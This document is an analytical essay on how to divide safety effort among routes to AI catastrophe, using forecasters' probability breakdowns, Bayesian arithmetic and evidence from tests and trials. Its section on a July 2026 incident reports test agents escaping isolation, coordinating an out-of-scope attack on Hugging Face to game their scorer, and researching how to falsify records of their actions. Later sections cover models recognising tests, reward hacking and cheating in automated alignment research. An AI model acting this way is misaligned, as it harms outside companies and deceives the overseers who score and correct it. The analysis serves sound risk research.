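Suppose that doubling the spending on any route cuts its probability by the same fraction. An extra $1 million raises spending by 1% on a route that receives $100 million but by only 0.1% on one that receives $1 billion, so the fractional cut in probability is about a tenth as large for the second route. The gain is that fractional cut multiplied by the route's removal value, so the next dollar does the most good on the route with the highest removal value per dollar already spent.

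In the example with routes of 30%, 5% and 5%, removing the large route is worth 8.1 times as much as removing a small one, so the large route has priority until it receives more than 8.1 times as much money as a small one. The table assumes that these are the probabilities at current spending, that each small route receives $100 million and that each doubling of spending cuts a route's probability by 10%. The table gives gains in thousandths of a percentage point.

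| Current spending on the 30% route | Gain from another $1 million on it | Gain from another $1 million on a 5% route |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 41 | 5.0 |
| $400 million | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| $800 million | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| $1.6 billion | 2.6 | 5.0 |

In the last row, the large route still accounts for most of the risk, but the next million should go to one of the small routes. If the large route had a probability of 30% and about 80% of the money, and the two small routes each had a probability of 5% and about 10% of the money, moving a little money in either direction would gain nothing.

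The threshold depends on how much spending reduces the risk from each route. If doubling the spending on a route cuts its risk by only 5% for the large route but by 10% for the small ones, the large route loses priority once it receives about four times as much. A person who expects AGI soon might use a lower threshold because they think alignment research has little time to produce results. Someone else with the same timeline might vote for more alignment spending because they think any money for it has to be spent now.

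Where to add effort depends on everyone's spending, including that of governments and AI companies. One respondent at the summit wanted the community to put less into preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and more into preventing an authoritarian state, which those agencies were more likely to create.

Respondents' preference for work on human takeover therefore sets only an upper limit on how dominant they could think misaligned takeover is. If they thought that both routes respond equally well to spending and that work on misaligned takeover receives 20 times as much money, they could consistently put its removal value at up to 20 times that of human takeover. If they thought it receives only twice as much, the limit would be twice that of human takeover.

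## Forecasters' breakdowns and what they imply for blocking misalignment

Several forecasters have published both a total risk and the part that comes from misaligned AI takeover. Those two numbers give a range for the fraction of risk that blocking takeover would remove. The high end assumes that the rescued futures are safe from every other route, and the low end assumes that they are as exposed to those routes as all other futures. If the routes share causes, the true fraction could fall below this range. These ranges are calculated from the forecasters' numbers and are not the forecasters' own estimates.

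### Estimates in which takeover carries most of the risk

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members have strong track records, published its views on AI risk. Eleven members took part. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Three of the results matter here:

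- a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100
- an 81% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2100
- a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind from AI, if somebody develops AGI by 2070

One writer divided the 25% chance of takeover by the 38% figure for total AI risk and concluded that takeover makes up about two thirds of that risk. Eli Lifland, who had published the forecasts, pointed out that the 38% assumes AGI arrives, while the 25% also covers futures in which it never does. He divided 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI to get a 31% chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives. Dividing that 31% by 38% raises takeover's share to about 82%.

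The corrected estimate is better but still combines answers to different questions. The 31% is for worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2100, and the 38% is for worlds where AGI arrives by 2070. If an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety work, the chance of takeover in the second set of worlds would be higher than 31%, and takeover's share would be above 82%. The 25% also excludes takeovers after 2100, while the 38% has no end date. The group gave AGI by 2100 only a 73% chance, and dividing by that instead of 81% raises the share to 90%. However, the 73% doesn't set aside earlier catastrophes, as the 25% does.

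Lifland also reported separate results for the five forecasters who, before joining, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk. They gave 14% for takeover, 86% for transformative AI and 23% for any AI catastrophe. The same arithmetic gives takeover a share of 71%, so its large share does not depend only on members who were already committed to the subject. Lifland wrote that he gave most weight to misaligned takeover but didn't consider the other kinds of AI catastrophe negligible.

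Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% in a 2026 online comment, and he named takeover as the main reason he expects mass deaths in that period. He gave no number for the other routes, so we can't calculate from his estimate how much of the total risk blocking takeover would remove. If the other routes would cause catastrophe 10% of the time without a takeover, blocking takeover would cut the total risk from 41.5% to 10%, a 76% reduction. If they would do so 30% of the time, the reduction would be 45%. Soares's figure of more than 90% also lacks a number for the other routes, because it covers only misalignment.

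### Estimates in which other routes carry as much or more

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, published a more detailed breakdown in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI, he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% has three parts:

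- 22% for AI takeover
- 9% for the death of most humans for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism
- 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy"

Takeover is the largest of the three, at 48% of the total. Christiano's total is also broader than Samotsvety's because it includes disasters that follow from a period of very fast technological change, and he said he wouldn't describe all of these as coming from AI.

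He split his 22% further, into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. An alignment method that worked only on the human-built systems would remove 21% to 33% of his total risk, while one that blocked both kinds of takeover would remove 33% to 48%.

A reader suggested that the other permanent failures, at 15%, might be a good target because so few people work on preventing them. Christiano replied that they were probably much harder to influence than takeover. They would come later, after a huge amount of superhuman AI labour had gone into the world's problems, so work done today would make less difference.

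In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander came closer than the other forecasters to giving a residual risk. He put a 20% chance on the possibility that the first AI systems humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he saw a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AI might be partly misaligned or obey a regime with abhorrent values, or there might be a bioweapon attack or nuclear war before superintelligence arrives. His total risk is therefore 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%.

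If futures in which hostile AI was prevented turned out like the rest, blocking that route would cut the total risk by 32%, to 30%. Some of the remaining risk also comes from misalignment, but Alexander didn't estimate how much. If partly misaligned AI accounts for a third of it, a method that prevented both hostile and partly misaligned systems would cut the total risk by about half, to 20–22%.

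Alexander puts the other routes as low as 30% partly because he thinks most successful coups by humans would probably turn out fine. He argues that a ruler with a secure position in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, which he thinks is rare. Someone who expects worse of such rulers would put the other routes above 30%, and would therefore expect blocking hostile AI to remove a smaller fraction of the risk.

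A critical reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, put much more of the risk outside misalignment. He estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. He reached the 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five safeguards all fail:

| Condition for catastrophe | Probability, given the conditions above it |
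|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods also fail | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

His estimate of the risk from misalignment depends mostly on the two alignment steps. He was optimistic about ordinary training because current models seem friendly and because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train for good behaviour in many different situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained this way to pick up a mix of drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour once it becomes much smarter. If each alignment step had a 50% chance of failing instead of 30%, his estimate for misalignment would be 7.2%, and its share of his total risk would rise from 25%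 to 47%. The order of his two routes therefore depends heavily on how well ordinary training works, a question on which he and Yudkowsky and Soares hold nearly opposite views.

Much more pessimistic forecasters can also put most of the risk on routes other than AI takeover. In an online debate about gradual loss of control, one participant put the chance of either gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power that ends democracy at roughly 40%. He put the chance of AI systems scheming against their developers at 20%, and thought safeguards would reduce the chance of direct takeover from this to about 10%. If the 40% and the 10% don't overlap, takeover makes up a fifth of his total risk.

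The announcement of Forethought's report on coups describes AI-enabled coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, though it gives no numbers for the comparison. If "comparable" means that the two account for equal shares of the risk, blocking misaligned takeover can remove at most half of the total.

### What blocking takeover would remove

The table covers every breakdown that includes a figure for the other routes, and its last three columns are calculated with the same arithmetic. The row for Alexander counts only AI systems that want to eliminate humanity.

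| Forecaster and outcome | Total risk | Takeover | Residual risk with takeover blocked | Fraction of risk removed | Gain from halving takeover (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety: any AI catastrophe | 38% | 31% | 7–10% | 73–82% | 13.9–15.5 |
| Christiano: most humans die | 20% | 11% | 9–10% | 49–55% | 4.9–5.5 |
| Christiano: future irreversibly damaged | 46% | 22% | 24–31% | 33–48% | 7.6–11.0 |
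| Alexander: extinction or curtailed potential | 44% | 20% | 24–30% | 32–45% | 7.0–10.0 |
| Critic of the book: extinction or disempowerment | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0–8.2% | 23–25% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Participant in the debate on gradual loss | 50% | 10% | 40–44% | 11–20% | 2.8–5.0 |

Blocking takeover reduces the risk in every row, but it removes most of the risk only for Samotsvety and, on one definition, for Christiano. The fraction removed can also be a poor guide to the gain in survival when forecasters' total risks differ. Blocking takeover removes a larger fraction of the critic's risk than of the debate participant's, but it adds only about 2.5 percentage points to the critic's chance of survival, compared with between 5.6 and 10 points to the participant's.

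By Samotsvety's forecasts, halving the chance of AI takeover would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than completely blocking every other AI route, which could reduce it by at most 7 percentage points. By the critic's estimates, halving the chance of takeover would reduce the risk by about 1.3 points, while halving the risk from other uses of AI would reduce it by about 4. He still called alignment research hugely important and encouraged his readers to take jobs in it. That is consistent with his estimates, because removing even a percentage point or two of existential risk would prevent an enormous amount of harm.

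All these gains come on top of the work that forecasters already expect. Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover by human-built AI would be about 50%, not 15%, if nobody made any effort to avoid it. On his view, the expected effort already prevents around 70% of that danger. Alexander thought that the chance of hostile AI would be 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encouraged, compared with 20% at their current level of effort. Lowering it from 50% to 20% cuts his total risk from 65% to 44%, a gain of 21 points. (The gain is smaller than 30 because three in ten of the rescued futures go wrong in another way.)

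The table therefore greatly understates what would be lost if everyone stopped working on alignment. It is a better guide to the most that additional work could still achieve.

The range of possible effort may be even wider. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compared five plans that assume decreasing amounts of political will and support from AI companies. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the best-supported plan and 75% under the weakest, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Moving from the weakest plan to the strongest would cut takeover risk by about 91%. That is close to blocking the route, but the remaining 7% is larger than the critic's whole estimate for misalignment.

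### Whether losing control is the central danger

These breakdowns mostly separate futures in which humans lose control of AI from futures in which they keep it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argued that this distinction is not fundamental. He thinks the danger lies in the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give, whether humans or machines use it. By ASI he means systems that outperform humans at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

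Nielsen built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen suggested candidates, such as an engineered virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, or mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. People might take centuries to discover such a technology unaided, or never discover it. ASI could find it quickly and enable many more people to use it.

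Aligning one system does not solve this problem, because someone else can build or modify another. Nielsen cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Armies, intelligence agencies and criminals would have reasons to remove the limits built into consumer products.

Nielsen also argued that alignment work brings the danger closer. Christiano's technique of training models on human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped it become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a race towards ASI. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen wrote that he believed many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he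 was wrong.

He denied that he was dismissing rogue AI or saying that people should worry about misuse instead, which is how some readers had interpreted him. His position is compatible with a high probability of misaligned takeover, provided the other routes to catastrophe are also likely and alignment work makes them more likely.

Nielsen gave no probabilities, but the breakdowns show how much alignment work would have to raise the risk from other routes to cancel its benefit. Suppose the work blocked takeover completely. On Samotsvety's figures, the remaining risk would have to nearly quadruple, at a minimum. On Christiano's broad definition, it would have to grow by 50% to 90%. On the critic's figures, an increase of about 30% would be enough, or about a sixth if the work only halved the risk of takeover. Nielsen's argument should therefore most worry people who already think misalignment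 is a small part of the danger.

Nielsen thought the best objection was that societies usually deal with new technologies as problems arise. They could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use ASI to strengthen their defences. He agreed that this approach has generally worked and expected it to keep working in the short term. But he doubted institutions could adapt if capabilities jumped suddenly, and he saw no reason defence must be as easy as attack.

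The strength of Nielsen's case also depends on how much alignment work speeds up ASI. If companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots attractive, the work brought the race forward only a little. His practical advice doesn't require knowing exactly how much. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences across society, and he thinks the second is nearly always the better contribution at the margin.

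### How the definition of catastrophe changes the share

In Christiano's estimates, takeover's share of the risk depends on how catastrophe is defined. If catastrophe means that humanity irreversibly damages its future, takeover makes up 48% of the risk. If it means that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points of risk, or 55%. The narrower definition excludes the 15 percentage points for dystopias and similar failures, but it also excludes about half of the takeover risk, because Christiano thinks AI systems might take control without killing most people.

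Blocking takeover removes a larger fraction of the risk under the narrower definition, but fewer percentage points. It lowers the chance that most humans die by 10 or 11 points, and the chance of an irreversibly damaged future by between 15 and 22 points. The absolute benefit is larger for protecting the future, though someone who compared only the fractions might think blocking takeover matters more for preventing deaths.

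As one reader pointed out, Christiano's 11% excludes any takeover that kills most people more than ten years after powerful AI arrives. Counting later deaths would raise takeover's share if the other causes of death mostly acted quickly, but might lower it if they were slower.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats takeover and extinction as separate outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, uses "takeover" for cases in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, excluding those in which they gain it through deals with humans that they largely honour. He thinks takeover would probably make the future much worse even if humans survived. If it happened, he guesses that about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with this account. Combining Greenblatt's 25% with Shlegeris's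 35% chance of takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction by that route. On the same view of AI, the chance of catastrophe is therefore about four times smaller if catastrophe means extinction rather than takeover.

Forecasters disagree about how often the broader kind of catastrophe would include mass death. According to one commenter, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by that date would make up at least three quarters of his total. Futures in which most humans die soon after powerful AI arrives make up 43% of Christiano's total, and not all of those futures end in extinction.

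The public debate often leaves the outcome undefined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that some people who estimate the probability of doom mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. "Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. One respondent to the survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security would not count a future as disempowered if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Another saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment but thought such a future might not be bad.

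The book's critic thinks that most of the value at stake is lost in futures where AI doesn't cause extinction. His estimate of misalignment's share would therefore probably be lower if the definition of catastrophe included futures that are merely much worse than they could have been. But he didn't put a probability on those futures, so his 25% share applies only to extinction and disempowerment.

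### How firm the numbers are

Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk from AI at 10–20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano similarly said that people should treat his own figures as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He would not recommend deferring even to his 15% for human-built AI, the only estimate closely related to his work.

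If the estimates for every route were off by the same factor, takeover's share would not change. But if Christiano's estimate for takeover alone were off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, takeover's share of his broad total could be anywhere from 38% to 58%.

Members of a group can also disagree more than their combined forecast suggests. Samotsvety's 25% for takeover combines individual forecasts from 3% to 91.5%, and its 38% for any AI catastrophe combines forecasts from 4% to 98%. The group didn't publish each member's two answers together, so the 82% share may not match what any member believed.

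A precise published number is no sign of a firm judgement either. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (2026) revises an earlier estimate partly because more intelligent AI systems had still hacked into outside databases and exchanged hidden messages. This behaviour weakened the author's hope that intelligence brings moral goodness, but the paper calls the evidence fairly weak and attributes part of the revision to a shift in "vibes" about whether moral truths exist.

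A more structured breakdown can help people find the source of a disagreement. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a tool that divides future worlds into branches, such as those where most of the danger comes from a single AI and those where it comes from several. Users choose the outcome and time frame, enter a probability for each branch, and see which entries affect their total most. While building the tool, Herrington and his colleagues noticed that they had hardly considered the danger that a powerful, otherwise aligned AI might make a catastrophic mistake. A breakdown that lists only misalignment and misuse could easily miss that danger, and blocking deliberate takeover would not remove it.

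The tool also includes worldviews for well-known people, but an AI system generated these from public statements, and the people have not endorsed them. These worldviews are no substitute for forecasters' own breakdowns.

A tree of this kind also doesn't show what would happen to a world after people removed its main danger. Each world belongs to only one branch at each level, so setting the risk in one branch to zero treats every world in it as safe from everything else. That always gives the high end of the range. With Christiano's broad definition, setting the takeover branch to zero appears to remove 48% of the risk, but other routes might still lead to catastrophe in enough of those worlds to lower the figure to 33%.

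## What tests, incidents and trials of remedies say about the routes

Forecasters admit that their numbers are close to guesses, so evidence from real AI systems could change their estimates substantially. Tests and incidents provide evidence about how likely each route is, and trials of remedies about its addressability, which is how much a given budget would raise the probability of survival.

### How far one piece of evidence can move the answer

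If an observation is twice as likely in a world where a route would cause catastrophe as in one where it wouldn't, it doubles the odds of catastrophe by that route. In the example with routes of 30%, 5% and 5%, evidence this strong about the 30% route raises its stand-alone probability to 46%. Equally strong evidence about the two 5% routes together raises the chance that at least one of them would cause catastrophe from 9.75% to 17.8%.

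| Odds that the evidence doubles | Total risk | Value of blocking the large route (points) | Fraction of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 27.1 | 73.5% |
| The large route | 51.4% | 41.7 | 81% |
| The small routes together | 42.4% | 24.7 | 58% |
| Both | 55.7% | 38.0 | 68% |

Evidence that doubles the odds of the small routes changes the fraction of risk removed by blocking the large route about twice as much as evidence that doubles the large route's odds, because it nearly doubles the risk that remains after the block. When evidence doubles the odds of both the large and small routes, blocking the large route lowers the total risk by more percentage points than before but removes a smaller fraction of it.

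How alarming an event looks is a poor guide to how much evidence it provides. An event that is about equally likely whether or not AI turns out safe should barely change the estimated odds of catastrophe. Related observations also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so a hundred copies of one model misbehaving together are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

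In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

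OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In their written reasoning, the agents that joined acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

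METR's finding on motive matters most for the probability of a takeover. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they were trying to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how that scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Many agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they aimed to fool the scorer, not human overseers.

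The incident is evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate against their instructions and harm an outside company. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting dangerous goals or are strong enough to take over. The agents were working toward a passing score, and activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, although OpenAI reported that agents later compromised more of its own systems.

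Two reasonable people could therefore change their estimates of the risk by very different amounts. Someone who expects takeover to come from systems that pursue their targets by any available means will think the incident much more likely in a world heading for takeover. Someone who expects takeover to require a lasting hidden goal may see the incident as weak evidence, because they think agents would cheat on impossible tasks in almost any world. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. But if the warning leads companies to improve their safeguards, the risk may end up lower than it was just after the news.

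METR's investigation did not cover what a forecaster would most want to know: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the investigators could not query it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents, for much of their analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

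The incident is also relevant to misuse. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking for these tests, and agents able to break into a company to get a score could presumably do it for a criminal. If the attack doubled the odds of both takeover and the small routes, the fraction of risk that blocking takeover removes would fall from 73.5% to 68%, even though the attack was a failure of control.

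### What a good alignment score is worth

Other evidence on misalignment is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model scored the best of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, though it said the tests still have limits.

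A good score is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would usually earn one too. Suppose a good score is certain if takeover would not happen and 80% likely if it would. The score is then only 1.25 times as likely in the safer case, and it lowers the probability of takeover from 30% to about 25.5%. Blocking the takeover route would still remove 70% of the total risk.

The 80% is hard to estimate, because models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

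Both ratings describe particular models and how people use them now, and neither is a probability. Most of the takeover risk in the forecasts comes from future systems that humans could no longer stop. A rating of "low" for today's models is therefore compatible with either a 5% or a 50% chance of eventual takeover.

### Misuse in a biology laboratory

Unlike misalignment, misuse has been studied in a randomised trial with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without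 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and they usually got further before they stopped. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would be a moderate hindrance, to 2.62.

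So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference was therefore 64% likely if the models doubled the odds and about 95% likely if they made no difference. The result favors no effect over a doubling by a ratio of about 1.5, which is weaker evidence than that in the table. The trial was less likely to miss a tripling of the odds, so the result is stronger evidence against the models helping that much.

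The trial also gives a rare check on expert forecasts in this area. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Both predictions were too high. That is a reason for some caution about the surveys, although forecasting eight weeks in a laboratory is very different from forecasting the next century.

Even success at these tasks would leave an attacker far from causing a catastrophe. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to want mass death, obtain everything unnoticed, succeed at much harder work and cause harm that public health systems could not contain. However, the trial may understate the risk, because the most dangerous attackers may be trained scientists and the models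 tested are more than a year old. Hong and his co-authors warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

Read generously, the result would halve the odds of misuse, one of the 5% routes. That would only slightly raise the value of blocking the dominant 30% route, which would remove 79% of the total risk instead of 73.5%.

### What a developer's biological ratings add

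The published ratings of newer models sound more worrying than the trial's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make, obtain and use known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model does not have "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel weapons, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

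The trial and the rating don't necessarily conflict. The models are a year of development apart, and "treating" a model as dangerous means deciding to apply safeguards, which a careful company might do before anyone has shown that novices succeed with the model's help. Still, the CB-1 rating makes the 2025 trial weaker evidence about the risk today.

The CB-2 judgement probably matters more for human extinction, because Nielsen's candidates for a cheap technology that could end humanity, such as mirror bacteria, would be novel. In an outside review of the same judgement for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's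 biological tests, so MCNAIR's advice seems to apply to it too.

The card also shows that one model can look better on one route and worse on another. Opus 5.5 scored best on the alignment audit, but when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A forecaster who took both results at face value would shift a little of the risk from misalignment to misuse, though the production safeguards might cancel the difference.

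### Routes without a comparable test

Human takeover has no equivalent of the biology trial. Researchers can give novices a laboratory, but they can't run a randomized trial of whether leaders with obedient AI armies seize power, though they can test some of the components. Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than Claude Opus 5. In long conversations, the released model's handling of requests about surveillance and influence operations got worse, while its handling of requests about biological weapons improved.

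These capabilities could help someone seize power, but the probability of human takeover depends more on who controls the strongest systems, whether those people want lasting power and whether other institutions could stop them. The secret loyalties that Forethought fears would also be hard to observe, since a plotter would try to hide them from any audit. Anthropic's risk report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but that claim covers only part of this danger and only within one company.

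War between states and gradual loss of control are no easier to test. A war would depend on how governments react to one another, and a gradual loss of control would develop over years across a whole economy, so examining a single model could not establish how likely either is.

The absence of alarming results is therefore only weak evidence against these routes, because no existing test would have produced such results. Anyone who leaves these routes out for lack of evidence will overestimate how much blocking the dominant route reduces the total risk. In the example, ignoring one of the two 5% routes makes blocking the 30% route appear to remove 85% of the total risk, when it actually removes 73.5%.

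Routes that are easy to test can also seem more likely than they are if only alarming results make the news. Suppose two routes each have a probability of 5%, and only one can be tested. The test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the route is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result should raise the estimate to 9.5%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 1.7%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two estimates average exactly 5%, so testing by itself doesn't make a route look more dangerous. But if the public hears only about alarming results, it will remember 9.5% for the tested route and 5% for the other.

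A null result, such as the one in the biology trial, may create the opposite bias, making the risk of misuse look smaller than it is if readers forget how little the trial could detect. The remedy for both biases is to ask, before the test, how likely each result would be if the route were real.

### A trial of remedies for misalignment

Evidence about remedies is newer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do alignment research. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor per method. Five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures:

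- sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty
- hallucination, social bias and privacy violations
- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) and with malicious instructions hidden in data

The best methods reduced all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

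The researchers paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost about $130 for that time, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea at $150 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of training the models and building the benchmarks.

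The comparison was uneven, as Chen and his co-authors acknowledge. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so reflected luck as well as skill. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and preserved general abilities, so the human results were easy to beat. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The comparison supports the claim that agents can search cheaply through many methods, but not that they are better alignment researchers.

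To estimate addressability from these results, we would need to know how much of the takeover risk comes from failures that benchmarks can measure. If a fifth of the 30% risk did, and cheap training halved that fifth, the risk would fall to 27% and the chance of survival would rise by 2.7 percentage points. If the risk comes entirely from systems that behave well in every test, the same training would not improve the chance of survival.

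Reward hacking was one of the ten failures in the trial, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to exploit a measure of success. But the trial mitigated reward hacking in a model with about two billion parameters and scored it with short benchmarks, while the attack involved hundreds of far more capable agents over several days. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only in work of that length, where each experiment takes much longer and agents can try fewer ideas. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

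In an early study on a much stronger model, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released version's 72%. Sonnet 5 chose its training methods using the same kind of audit, so the score probably overstates how well the training worked.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves questions without a clear right answer, which neither humans nor AI systems can easily check. Automated research on such questions could look compelling and still contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then deploy a dangerous system believing that it was safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem,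 so their success is weak evidence about the cases where it arises.

They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most were attempts to get a luckier score by resubmitting the same model, and none became a reported result. Similar cheating would be harder to catch in work without a reliable score.

### Remedies for misuse

Two of the ten failures, compliance with jailbreaks and with hidden malicious instructions, are mainly ways for people to misuse a model, so the trial also tested protection against misuse. The agents' methods reduced both failures. Some technical work evidently helps block more than one route, though a model that refuses harmful requests on a benchmark may still comply with a determined attacker.

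The biology trial gives a rough limit on what such safeguards could achieve. If AI multiplies the chance of success on a laboratory task by 1.4, a filter that removed all of its help would prevent about 30% of the successes among people using it. The rest would still succeed with the internet alone. At the upper end of the trial's interval, the filter would prevent 62%. The limit could be higher for today's models, because they may help more.

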